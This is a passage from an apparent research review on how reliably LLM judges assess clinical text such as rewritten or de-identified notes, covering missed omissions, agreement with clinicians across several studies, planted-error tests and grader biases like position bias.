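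Consistent with this, scores rose by 35.7% on average when Fu and colleagues put a marker wherever a line was missing. De-identification software that masks words leaves such markers, while a rewriter fills the gaps with smooth prose. A judge should therefore notice lost facts more easily in a masked note than in a rewritten one, though neither study tested this.

The exact detection rates may not carry over to released medical text. A good scribe leaves much of the conversation out of a note, so a judge has to decide which omissions matter. Released text is usually much closer to its source, which should make omissions easier to spot. But its rewriter was told to remove things, so the judge must separate intended removals from unintended ones.

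Other evidence suggests that judges struggle with completeness more generally. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots' answers to patients' questions, where there is no source text and the judge must know what a good answer would include. They measured AUC, the probability that the judge ranks a randomly chosen incomplete answer below a randomly chosen complete one, for which chance is 0.5. It ranged from 0.49 to 0.66 across three models and several prompts. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers.

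Judges can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, and a validation study that compares only verdicts would count that as a success. When the judge and the clinicians agreed that an answer was incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician noted missing advice about not lifting weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the model flagged a missing warning about pre-eclampsia.

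### What restored detection

Fox and colleagues first tried the obvious fixes: telling the judge to look for omissions, rewording the prompt, taking eight votes instead of one, and letting an automated search rewrite the prompt. Most of these changed how many notes the judge flagged, both good and bad, without making it much better at telling them apart.

Two methods did help, and both make the judge list facts and check them one by one. The first is a pipeline like the one described above. It lists about 38 facts per consultation and flags a note if any critical fact is missing. On the main test, it flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission, 39.7% of notes with a critical omission, and 2.7% of clean notes. Each flag includes the missing fact, so a person can check it in seconds.

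The second method is a single prompt from the automated search, which tells the judge to list the transcript's facts and then look for each one in the note. It worked only when the researchers turned on reasoning and gave the model enough room to carry out the instruction. It caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and flagged 6.2% of clean ones. It cost about 5 cents per note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline. It returns a score, and a score below 10 does not by itself identify the problem.

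The list of facts accounts for only part of the gain. On a subset of the notes, a plain judge scored 0.57 on omissions. It scored 0.63 when given the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score, and 0.79 when asked for a separate verdict on each fact. With extra reasoning but no list, the plain judge scored 0.67.

How the verdicts are combined also affects how many omissions are caught. The average share of facts found was 95.3% in clean notes and 92.9% in notes with an omission, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes an average. When the threshold on this average was set to flag 2.1% of clean notes, it caught 7.6% of the omissions. Applying the rule about critical facts to the same verdicts caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

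As its design implies, the pipeline tends to miss made-up facts because it rewards a note for including more content. In ten pairs where the flawed note contained a made-up fact, the pipeline scored 0.30, meaning it usually preferred the flawed note. The single prompt avoids this problem and scored 0.98 on added and altered content.

Neither method reliably detects when a fact is missing from its proper place but restated elsewhere. Of 57 such omissions, the pipeline caught none and the single prompt caught four. It is debatable how serious these omissions are, since a careful reader could still find the fact, but a doctor who checks only the allergy section would miss an allergy mentioned elsewhere.

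Thresholds set on planted errors also need resetting before use on real notes. In a companion study, *One note in three* (2026), the researchers collected 565 notes that three commercial scribes had written for 142 consultations, and a panel of language models confirmed 618 of 5,898 suspected errors. Fox and colleagues ran their methods on 261 of these notes. The pipeline flagged 52% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22% of those with no confirmed error, while the single prompt flagged 85% and 44%, respectively. Some of these false alarms may be real errors that the panel had rejected or never seen. With its threshold reset, the single prompt caught 32% of the notes with a confirmed omission at a 5% false-alarm rate.

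### How much the physicians' ratings support

In nearly all of this study, language models check language models. The main human evidence comes from one physician, who is also an author and designed the materials being rated. The physician answered 70 items in one 58-minute sitting. Ten of them were notes on which the pipeline and the best simple judge disagreed. The physician sided with the pipeline on all ten, without being told which verdict came from which.

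That result is limited evidence because in six of the ten cases, the pipeline had identified the exact fact that the researchers removed, so the physician was confirming a known absence. With only ten cases, the true rate could also be as low as 72%.

The physician's grades also cast doubt on the pipeline's "critical" labels. In a second sitting, the physician reviewed ten of the facts that had triggered a flag and, grading blind, rated only one critical. After seeing more context, the physician rated six critical and considered all ten clinically material. A hospital using the physician's stricter standard would get fewer flags and probably catch fewer omissions.

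A clinician from outside the team graded the severity of 12 findings from the companion study. Nine grades matched the existing ones exactly and the other three differed by one level, which supports the severity scale. However, no outside clinician has judged whether the planted omissions are real documentation failures, and Fox and colleagues call this the main unresolved question about validity. They work for a company that sells evaluation tools and designed the pipeline themselves, but they have released the benchmark and prompts for others to test.

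The difference between how well judges catch omissions and how well they catch factual mistakes may be specific to LLMs. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of planted errors, and did about equally well on both types.

### Qualifying a judge with planted errors

A team that cannot afford many clinicians can at least check whether a judge catches known errors. Singh, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) did this in *AegisVox* before measuring clinical fidelity in speech. Their system disguises the voices in recorded medical conversations and replaces identifying words. They tested it on 390 conversations, all simulated or without real patients.

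GPT-5.4 extracted 25,778 atomic facts from transcripts of the original recordings. It then searched a new transcript of each disguised recording for evidence of every fact and labelled the fact preserved, partial, missing, contradicted or uncertain. Only facts labelled "preserved" count towards the main score.

To qualify for this task, a judge had to pass a test of 45 cases, three for each of 15 kinds of change. Nine cases were harmless, such as an exact copy, a paraphrase or a swapped name. The other 36 contained planted errors, such as a deleted critical fact, a flipped negation or a wrong dose. The researchers repeated the cases with changes to the prompt and the order of the material, for 360 judgements in all. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B, a smaller model from another developer, both met the pass marks. Qwen3-32B caught 35 of the 36 errors and accepted all nine harmless cases.

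The two qualified judges then labelled the same 600 facts in three versions of the recordings. Where Qwen gave a consistent answer, they agreed on 79% of facts, with kappas between 0.25 and 0.34. Because most facts were preserved, two judges who used each label as often as these did would have agreed on roughly 70% by chance. At least one judge must have been wrong on the facts where they disagreed, about a fifth of the total, although both had passed the qualifying test almost perfectly.

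A pass shows little more than that the judge can recognise a clear error. With only three cases of each kind, a judge that catches all three could still have a true detection rate as low as 44%. Planted errors also tend to be more clear-cut than natural ones. In the scribe study, the best simple design scored 0.94 on the researchers' own additions and alterations but 0.83 on errors that physicians had labelled in other texts, although it had no source text to consult for the physician-labelled errors.

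The larger difference from clinicians' judgement is in the choice of cases. Whoever plants an error already knows it is one, so the test leaves out cases that require clinical judgement. For example, a clinician planning treatment would not accept "a treatment change" as a summary of stopping azathioprine, but one counting cases of the disease might not care. A judge can pass every planted case and still misjudge summaries like this one. Singh and colleagues likewise say their test covers known changes, not agreement with clinicians.

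In a control worth copying, the researchers transcribed the original, undisguised recordings again and had GPT-5.4 check the new transcripts against the same list of facts. It labelled 24,998 of the 25,778 facts as preserved, or 96.97%. The disguise cannot have caused the missing 3%, so it must come from differences in transcription and the judge's response to them. When the judge received the identical transcript, it found all but three facts.

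The other scores should be compared with the control's 97%, not with 100%. Changing only the voices, for example, lowered preservation to 77.9%. For written notes, an equivalent control is to score a harmless paraphrase of the source, or the source itself, as Duong and colleagues did with their unedited texts. Such a control tests only for false alarms, not for missed errors.

Singh and colleagues' separate labels also show a difference that the main score does not. Two ways of replacing identifying words preserved almost the same share of facts, 77.4% and 77.3%, but the judge found 391 contradictions with the first and 479 with the second. A contradicted allergy is usually more dangerous than a missing one, because a careful doctor will ask about allergies if none are recorded.

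### What missed omissions do to the trade-off

Researchers often choose between rewriters by plotting privacy against fidelity. If the fidelity judge misses omissions, deleting more text will improve the privacy score while barely lowering the fidelity score.

Suppose a source has 40 clinical facts. One rewriter replaces four of them with plausible false details and keeps the rest. Another deletes 12 and changes nothing else. Assume an LLM judge notices 85% of altered facts and 20% of missing ones, and deducts the same amount for each error it notices.

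| Rewriter | Facts altered | Facts deleted | Facts really intact | Judge's fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces details | 4 | 0 | 90% | 91.5% |
| Deletes details | 0 | 12 | 70% | 94% |

The rewriter that destroyed three times as many facts gets the higher fidelity score. It will probably score higher on privacy too, because it leaves fewer details for an attacker or a privacy judge to find. With these numbers, the fidelity judge ranks the rewriters correctly only if it detects more than 28% of the deletions.

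A researcher who tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the best combined score will tend to select, without intending to, whichever prompt deletes most, because the judge is worst at detecting deletions. For the cardiologist, the resulting text might read "A woman in her fifties coughed up blood after a treatment change." The sentence is fluent and true, and without the disease it fits thousands of women in the hospital's catchment area, but it is useless to anyone studying the disease.

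The example may exaggerate the problem when much of the text is deleted. Fu and colleagues found that models were better at spotting missing lines when more lines were missing, possibly because longer gaps are easier to reconstruct. A judge would probably notice that the main diagnosis was missing. The greater danger is moderate deletion of easily overlooked details such as allergies, doses and negative findings.

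Researchers can test for this before they compare rewriters. They can delete 10%, 30% and then 50% of the clinical facts from a sample of source notes and check whether the judge's fidelity score falls accordingly. If the score barely changes, it cannot counterbalance the privacy score. The shortened notes need to read naturally, because a visible gap or placeholder would give the judge a clue that is absent from a smooth rewrite.

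## How far LLM judges agree with clinicians on clinical quality

Tests with planted errors leave out some cases, so researchers also compare LLM judges with clinicians who rate the same texts. On some tasks the judges agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with each other, but on others they agree clearly less. Nearly all of this evidence comes from summaries of patients' records and answers to medical questions, so it applies only partly to de-identified or rewritten notes.

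### The closest agreement

Three studies report especially close agreement between LLM judges and clinicians. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) had a judge score summaries of patients' records on PDSQI-9, a questionnaire covering nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) built a system that checks each statement in an account of a hospital stay against the patient's other notes. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) used a judge to check a Mayo Clinic chatbot's answers to patients' questions about their operations.

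| | Record summaries | Accounts of hospital stays | Answers about operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Croxford and colleagues | Chung and colleagues | Collaco and colleagues |
| Judge model | o3-mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Texts | 40 summaries | 13,290 statements about 100 patients | 1,285 answers to 112 patients |
| Clinicians | 7 | 25, three per statement | 3, two per answer |
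| Judge with clinicians | ICC 0.818 | 92.7% at best | 93.1%, kappa 0.852 |
| Clinicians with each other | ICC 0.867 | 88.5% at best | In a supplement |

The PDSQI-9 judge, which took 22 seconds per summary instead of ten minutes, had an ICC of 0.818 with physicians. That figure compares the median score from seven physicians with the median from seven runs of the judge, so it probably overstates how well one run would agree with one physician. Croxford and colleagues also replaced one physician with the judge and found no significant change in the panel's ICC. That is a fairer comparison, but one rater in seven has limited influence on the result, so a mediocre judge might also produce no significant change.

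The ICC also seems to pool the scores for all the qualities. Its published 95% interval is 0.77 to 0.85, which would fit a few hundred separate scores, while forty summaries alone would give roughly 0.68 to 0.90. If the physicians and the judge both find these summaries easy to read but poor at drawing information together, this raises the ICC even if the judge cannot tell which summaries left something out. The ICC is therefore weak evidence of agreement on thoroughness, the quality that covers omissions.

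Agreement with the physicians also depended on the model. The physicians gave one summary a median score of 2 out of 5 for how well it synthesised its information. The judge, o3-mini, also gave it a 2, while the older GPT-4o gave it a 5 and praised its "excellent synthesis". A group of o3-mini agents that discussed each summary did slightly worse than o3-mini alone, with an ICC of 0.768. On a second task, scoring 31 summaries of patients' active diagnoses, o3-mini's ICC was 0.710.

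VeriFact splits an account into statements and retrieves up to 50 relevant facts from the patient's record for each one. Llama then classifies each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by the record. The best results were on accounts written by a language model. On whole sentences, VeriFact agreed with clinicians 92.7% of the time, while clinicians agreed with each other 84.7% of the time. On single facts, the figures were 88.8% and 88.5%. The abstract compares VeriFact's 92.7% for whole sentences with the clinicians' 88.5% for single facts.

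These comparisons are biased in VeriFact's favour, because Chung and colleagues measured it against the clinicians' consensus but measured the clinicians against one another. A rough correction treats the labels as if there were only two and assumes that clinicians make mistakes independently. An extra clinician would then agree with the majority of three on about 90% of sentences and 93% of single facts. VeriFact agreed with the consensus slightly more often than that on sentences and slightly less often on single facts. The comparisons also favour VeriFact because its figures are the best from many settings tried on the same data.

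The three clinicians agreed mainly on statements that were supported. When at least one of them marked a statement in an AI-written account as unsupported, their agreement was 31% to 34%, about what you would get if one clinician objected and the other two did not. In that case the majority vote overrules the objector, and an LLM judge that flags the same problem counts as wrong.

The perioperative judge gave each answer one of four labels, based on whether the question was within the chatbot's remit and whether the chatbot had handled it properly. Its 93.1% agreement with the physicians is strong, since chance alone would produce about 53%. The physicians found 357 answers unsatisfactory and 928 satisfactory. The judge rejected 322 of the unsatisfactory answers (90%) and 50 of the satisfactory ones (5%).

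The judge probably agreed with the physicians more often because it followed the same sequence of decisions, was given the hospital's approved guidance, and used a prompt that the researchers had refined on 132 invented questions before the test. But the judge and the chatbot both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may miss the same errors. Each patient contributed about 11 answers on average, which makes the true uncertainty larger than the published interval of 91.7% to 94.5%. The judge rejected 50 answers that the physicians had accepted, half of them on the grounds that they were incomplete or not specific enough.

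*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) reports another favourable result, on a task closer to a fidelity judge's. A jury of ten language models decided whether particular facts were present in clinical summaries. Its kappa with the majority vote of seven physicians was 0.81, against 0.67 for a single physician. The 95% intervals, 0.66 to 0.92 and 0.49 to 0.83, overlap a lot, so it is safer to conclude that the jury was about as good as one physician than that it was better. On summaries from a second system, the jury's kappa was 0.75.

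### When clinicians disagree with each other

*MedHELM* (2025), a large collection of medical tests for language models, uses a jury of models to score open-ended answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity. Clinicians also rated some of the answers from two of the tests, one on communicating with patients and one on writing clinical notes. The jury's ICC with the clinicians was 0.47, higher than the average ICC between pairs of clinicians.

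An ICC of 0.47 is low, and the method overstates the agreement. The researchers first rescaled each rater's scores to the same average and spread, so a jury that always scored a point too high would not be penalised. They also used the version of the ICC that describes the average of two raters. The single-rater equivalent is 0.47 / (2 − 0.47), or about 0.31. As with VeriFact, comparing the jury with the clinicians' average also favours the jury.

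Disagreement among physicians also limits what HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, can show. Physicians wrote criteria specific to each conversation, and GPT-4.1 grades whether a response meets each one. The measure of agreement is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians, while the physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme. The paper attributes GPT-4.1's score mostly to the physicians' own disagreements, which affect about 22.5% of cases and leave no way for a grader to match every physician.

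A smaller comparison suggests that this is only part of the explanation. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts the benchmark for Japan, compares LLM graders with physicians on 52 of the original English cases. Agreement between the LLM graders and the physicians scored 0.667 to 0.674, compared with 0.728 for agreement among the physicians.

*Healthier LLMs* (2026) tested an LLM judge on 100 answers to public health questions. The judge agreed with one of two human reviewers about as well as the reviewers agreed with each other, with kappas of about 0.55 and 0.56 respectively. Factual consistency was the hardest quality for both the judge and the reviewers to assess reliably.

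### Rubrics written for each case

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, tested whether a language model could write the scoring criteria, not just apply them. They studied software that turns a recorded consultation into entries in the patient's chart, using 823 cases, 736 of them real. For each case, two of 20 clinicians each wrote a rubric listing what the note should record, and OpenAI's o3 wrote a third. An LLM then scored ten notes per case against all three rubrics.

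The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. They repeated this for seven versions of the software.

| Median tau | First four versions | Last three versions |
|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians' rubrics | 0.47–0.57 | 0.38–0.43 |
| A clinician's rubric and o3's | 0.34–0.44 | 0.42–0.46 |

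Shah and colleagues attribute the convergence partly to notes that were too good to tell apart and partly to better LLM rubrics. But o3 wrote one rubric per case, so its rubrics apparently stayed the same from version to version while the notes changed. The notes' median score rose from about 84% to 95%. On average, agreement between the clinicians' rubrics fell by about 0.12, while their agreement with o3's rubrics rose by about 0.06. Roughly two-thirds of the convergence therefore came from the clinicians' rubrics agreeing less with each other.

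The study is weaker evidence about LLM judges than its size suggests, because an LLM did all the scoring, even with clinicians' rubrics. As a check on the LLM, the researchers accepted a clinician's rubric only if the LLM, using that rubric, consistently scored the clinician's favourite note above their least favourite. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. Some of the failures may have been early drafts, or cases where the notes hardly differed. Still, the LLM often could not reliably reproduce a clinician's preference from the clinician's written criteria. Clinicians found it hardest to write criteria for treatment plans, who said what, and patients' emotions.

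A rubric cost about $29.50 when a clinician wrote it and 2 cents when o3 did. Canvas Medical, which makes the software, funded the work.

### Five judges and six Rwandan clinicians

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favourable results. Rwandan community health workers wrote 524 questions of the kind they might ask a clinician. Five language models and local clinicians answered them, producing about 3,000 answers. Six general practitioners from a district hospital rated the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, omission of important information, likelihood of harm and understanding of the local context. Two of them scored each answer and discussed it until their scores were no more than one point apart.

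Five LLM judges used the same criteria. A judge matched the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

| Judge | Criteria matched, of 11 | General tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | Mixed |
| MedGemma | 3 | Mixed |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Too harsh on 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Too lenient on 8 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Mixed |

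Claude's four matches did not include irrelevant content or demographic bias. Every judge except GPT-5 was too lenient on irrelevant content, and every judge failed on demographic bias. The judges gave nearly all the answers a perfect score for avoiding bias based on age, sex, ethnicity or wealth, while the local clinicians found bias in some of them. The judges did not fail in the same way on understanding of the local context. Williams and colleagues treat the result on bias as a serious weakness, though their only standard was the clinicians' opinion. The result matters for rewritten notes because a rewriter that invents a new job or family background for a patient could introduce a stereotype that a judge might not notice.

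A match on a criterion means only that the judge's and clinicians' average scores were close. They could still have disagreed about which answers were good. The judges were generally lenient about irrelevant content but not about omissions, yet they may not have found the same omissions as the clinicians. DeLucia and colleagues found that even when a judge and clinicians both called an answer incomplete, they usually differed on what was missing.

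Agreement on individual answers was low. The average weighted kappa was 0.22 between a judge and a clinician, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two judges. The kappa between clinicians was low even though they had discussed their scores, perhaps because most scores fell close together.

Combining the judges into a jury helped a little. The best jury matched the clinicians on five criteria, but the researchers had chosen its weights to fit the clinicians' scores, so it might do worse on new answers. A jury with equal weights matched them on only one criterion.

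HealthBench's developers had reported that GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria they assessed. Williams and colleagues suggest that the format of the criteria explains some of the difference. A HealthBench criterion might be a yes-or-no question about whether a response gives a particular drug and dose, whereas the Rwandan criteria were general and scored from 1 to 5. The researchers also used a simple prompt without Rwandan clinical guidelines, which might have helped the judges.

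Agreement also varied by language. MedGemma and GPT-5 matched the clinicians less well in Kinyarwanda than in English. *HealMed* (2026) compared a judge with medical experts on 15 questions in each of three languages, using a concordance coefficient that is 1 for identical scores. The coefficient was 0.77 in Thai, 0.56 in Chinese and 0.11 in Japanese. Even in Japanese, 64% of the judge's scores were within one point of the experts' on a five-point scale, so reporting only that percentage would hide the poor agreement. With so few questions, the ranking of the languages is uncertain.

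### Which criteria are easy to agree on

Two studies each compare criteria within the same judge and raters, which avoids most of the problems of comparing across studies. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a senior ophthalmologist and a resident rated 640 answers to questions about eyes. The judge was a pair of models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek V3, with a Llama model to break ties. In *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026) studied how watermarks affect medical answers. Watermarks are hidden statistical patterns that make AI-written text traceable. One physician checked their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, on 650 samples of models' reasoning about medical exam questions.

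| Criterion | What the rater looks for | Kappa, judge with physician | Kappa, physician with physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye answers: accuracy | A clinical error or a conflict with the reference answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Eye answers: empathy | Explicit acknowledgement of feelings | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Eye answers: completeness | A medical question left unanswered | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Exam answers: confident error | Reasoning built on a false premise | 0.76 | One physician |
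| Exam answers: invented term | A drug or disease that does not exist | 0.75 | One physician |
| Exam answers: self-contradiction | Two statements that cannot both be true | 0.60 | One physician |
| Exam answers: misread clue | A number, side or time copied wrongly from the question | 0.44 | One physician |
| Exam answers: misapplied term | A real medical term used wrongly | 0.42 | One physician |

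Judges generally do better when an error is visible in the text itself. For example, "pentaprazole" is an invented drug, which anyone can check against a list of drugs. A misapplied term is harder to catch. One answer stated that benzodiazepines make a channel in nerve cells stay open for longer, when they actually make it open more often. Every word in that answer is real, so the rater has to know the mechanism to spot the error.

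Agreement was much higher on empathy than on completeness, even though empathy sounds more subjective. The top empathy score was reserved for answers that explicitly acknowledged the patient's feelings, which a rater can see in the text. The completeness score was based on an equally explicit criterion, whether the answer addressed every medical question in the patient's message. But to apply it, a rater has to list those questions and notice when one has no answer. The judge also gave higher completeness scores than the senior ophthalmologist did, which fits Fox and colleagues' finding that judges tend to miss omissions.

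The judge's agreement on accuracy may also have been high because it compared each answer with a reference answer that the senior ophthalmologist had prepared. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the judge also agreed better with the resident (0.75) than the two doctors agreed with each other. The researchers had also added extra answers that the judge had marked as wrong, so that errors made up about half the sample. The same rate of agreement would give a lower kappa where errors are rare, as the earlier example of safe and unsafe texts showed.

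The low kappa for misread clues is an exception to the pattern, and it is worrying for the use of LLM judges on rewritten notes. Miscopying a number, a side of the body or a time is a concrete error that a judge can check against the question, and it closely resembles an altered dose or date in a rewritten note. Such errors were uncommon in many of the answers, which may partly explain the low kappa, because rarity tends to lower it. Rieff and colleagues use rarity to explain their low kappas for spelling, formatting and garbled language, but the physician's kappas with the judge on those were all 0.66 or higher. The lowest values were for misapplied terms and misread clues, which are errors of medical content.

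Giving the judge the evidence it needs makes a large difference. *MATRI* (2026), on an assistant for maternal health questions, reports that early versions of its judge agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time when they weren't given the medical passages retrieved for each answer. The researchers say it was critical to supply those passages and ask the judge whether they supported each claim.

The choice of judge matters even when the criteria are explicit. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), LLM judges decided whether answers in Chinese met criteria written for each case. Measured against physicians' judgments, GPT-5.1 had a macro F1 of 0.759 and the researchers' own judge had 0.826.

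### What carries over to rewritten notes

None of these studies had clinicians compare a source note with its rewritten version. The closest check is in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, on 20 hand-labelled de-identified notes.

Studies of summaries are relevant because the judge compares a text with its source. But a good summary leaves out most of the source, whereas a rewritten note should keep nearly everything except what identifies the patient. PDSQI-9 measures whether a summary keeps what a particular doctor needs, and its score also includes qualities, such as brevity, that have little to do with whether a rewrite is faithful.

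VeriFact's method would transfer more directly, but only for detecting errors in what the text states. It would probably mark everything in the cardiologist's released text as supported, and Chung and colleagues acknowledge that it does not address omissions.

Their study also gives some evidence about masked text, because its hospital records came from MIMIC-III, a public collection in which placeholders replace identifying details. The placeholders sometimes obscured the meaning and led to wrong labels. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones would avoid that problem, but a judge would mark every false detail as unsupported unless its instructions specified which details the rewriter may change. The agreement figures above do not measure how well a judge follows such instructions.

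*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* instead tests for omissions, using a jury that checks whether listed facts are still present. A similar jury would probably catch the cardiologist's missing allergy line, but it is less clear how it would judge a fact that is only partly kept, such as one reduced to "a treatment change".

Studies of answers to patients are the least applicable here because the judge usually has no source note to check against and relies on guidelines, a reference answer or its own medical knowledge. They still show which kinds of criteria are difficult for LLM judges.

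It is reasonable to hope that an LLM judge will agree with clinicians about as closely as they agree with each other if it has the source, a list of facts and a yes-or-no question about each fact. If the judge instead gives a single rating of how completely a rewritten note kept the original content, the kappa of 0.44 for completeness is a better guide to the likely agreement than the figures above 0.8.

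Newer models have since replaced most of these judges, including o3-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and Llama 3.1. The newer models are probably better at checking facts, but that may not raise their agreement with clinicians who disagree among themselves. It could even lower agreement if the models find errors that the clinicians missed. Newer models can also still miss omissions, as Fox and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed.

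Some researchers still use older, smaller judges. *Beyond the Individual* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to score clinical notes written by AI agents, with a small human check. The good result for o3-mini in the PDSQI-9 study does not support that choice, because even the full-size GPT-4o was further from the physicians' scores than o3-mini on almost every quality.

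## Systematic biases of LLM graders

LLM judges tend to overlook information that a text omits. Their scores also depend on things that should not matter, such as the order in which they read two texts, the length of the texts, and which model wrote them. Because these errors are systematic, scoring more notes does not remove them, and they can change which of two rewriting methods looks better.

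The table defines the main ones. The mechanisms are mostly hypotheses.

| Bias | What goes wrong | Proposed mechanism | Usual measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position bias | The verdict depends on which text comes first | Order tips the choice when the judge is unsure | Swap the texts and count changed verdicts |
| Length bias | Longer text wins even if the extra words add nothing | The judge treats length as a sign of completeness | Compare a text with a padded version |
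| Preference for own output | A judge rates its own model's text higher than other judges do | Text in a model's own style is more predictable to it | Compare its rating with other judges' ratings of the same text |
| Preference for model-written text | Model prose beats human prose more often than experts think it should | Judges reward surface features that models share | Compare the judge's choices with experts' |
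| Leniency | Scores run above the experts' scores | Perhaps developers' training of models to be agreeable | Average the signed differences |
| Drift to the middle | Good texts score too low and poor ones too high | A typical score limits the error of an unsure judge | Compare scores at each level of quality |
| Sensitivity to prompt and seed | Rewording the prompt or repeating the run changes the score | New wording changes what a criterion means, and models choose words partly at random | Vary the prompt, or the seed that starts the random choices |

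### The German hospital audit

Pakull and colleagues tested for most of these biases at University Hospital Essen. Six open-weight models judged German texts that clinicians had already rated.

| Texts | What the judge returned | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| 105 summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Scores from 1 to 5 on seven criteria | 3 or 4 per summary |
| 97 summaries of nursing records | Scores on eight criteria, yes or no on two | At least 4 per summary |
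| 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one human-written and one by a model | A choice on each of five criteria | 4 per pair |
| 710 sections of letters to cancer patients | Pass or fail for errors | 2 per section |

Each format had four prompt configurations. The plain prompt used the criteria as the human raters had seen them. A second added detailed rules from the raters' training material, and a third added example judgments. In the fourth, three of the models voted as a jury using the plain prompt.

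The researchers then worked out what would change if a well-aligned judge for each format replaced the experts. For scores and pairwise choices, the judge was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with example judgments.

The scores fell in a different category from the experts' consensus 57.2% of the time. Some of this is ordinary disagreement. On the nursing summaries, most judges' average distance from the experts' median score was statistically indistinguishable from the human benchmark of 0.82 points. On the report summaries, where the benchmark was 0.53, every judge did significantly worse.

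Most of gpt-oss-120b's errors on a given criterion went in the same direction. It rated accuracy 0.66 points too high on the report summaries and 0.56 points too high on the nursing summaries. It rated thoroughness too low, by 0.48 and 1.05 points respectively. On the report summaries, a fidelity score that averaged accuracy and thoroughness would be only 0.09 points too high, which would hide both errors. The low thoroughness scores don't prove that the judge detected missing facts, since a judge can mark every summary down without distinguishing complete summaries from incomplete ones.

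On the discharge summaries, the judge's verdict differed from the experts' in 41.7% of comparisons. The experts favoured the human-written summary in 84.6% of comparisons and the model's in 7.4%, with 8.0% tied. The judge favoured the human-written summary in 66.3% and the model's in 33.7%, and never declared a tie. Picking winners at random in the judge's proportions would have produced about the same rate of disagreement with the experts (about 41%), and always choosing the human-written summary would have produced only about 15%.

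For the patient letters, the researchers chose Qwen3-235B with detailed rules, the judge with the highest detection rate and the lowest AC1. It still missed about 10% of the sections with major or critical errors (95% interval 5% to 18%).

The judges' scores diverged most from the experts' where the experts were unanimous. Pakull and colleagues interpret this as drift toward the middle of the scale. But their divergence measure, which compares the spread of the judge's scores with the spread of the experts', penalizes small differences heavily when the experts agree. If four experts all give a 5 and the judge gives a 4, the two sets of scores don't overlap at all. If the experts give 3, 4, 4 and 5, the same 4 fits well. Measured by distance from the experts' median, the judges were slightly closer when the experts agreed. The evidence for drift is therefore weak, but a hospital still can't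 assume that a judge will score the clear cases correctly.

The audit used only German texts from one hospital, and with just 35 pairs of discharge summaries, the interval around 41.7% runs from 27% to 58%. Each set of texts was judged in only one format, so the judges' poor results on pairwise choices could be due to the format or to the discharge summaries. The audit also leaves out closed frontier models, because EU data protection law restricts sending patient data to outside companies.

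### Position bias

Every judge in the audit showed position bias. When the researchers swapped the order of the two discharge summaries, between 17% and 34% of the verdicts changed, depending on the judge.

Frontier judges have little position bias, as commonly measured by how far the first text's share of wins departs from 50%. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on answers to general questions and found departures of 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 8.3 for GPT-5.4. The departure was 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B, a small model, even though its verdicts were almost identical across repeated runs. Repeating a run in the same order therefore does not test for position bias.

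A small departure from 50% can also hide many unstable verdicts, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), on advertising in chatbot answers, 27% to 32% of the verdicts by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed when the order was swapped. The bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from 50% by only 4.1 points in the tests by Norman and colleagues, but order affected 908 of its verdicts on news summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026). In 794 of those cases it chose whichever text came second, and in one it chose whichever came first.

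The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when two candidates are close in quality, as rewrites of the same note often are. Two versions of the invented cardiologist's note might differ only in whether they say she had "a treatment change" or "a change in immunosuppression", and a judge that overlooks this difference may choose based on the order in which the versions appear.

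The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and call it a tie if the verdicts conflict. This stops a method from winning because of its place in the prompt, but it also discards information. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to tell when too little is left. If a judge has a real preference and picks the preferred text with probability p regardless of order, the two runs conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. A higher rate means that the judge is following the order. In the paper's tests of older open models, Google's Gemma 2 reversed 78.8% of its verdicts, so only about a fifth of the comparisons gave any information about the texts.

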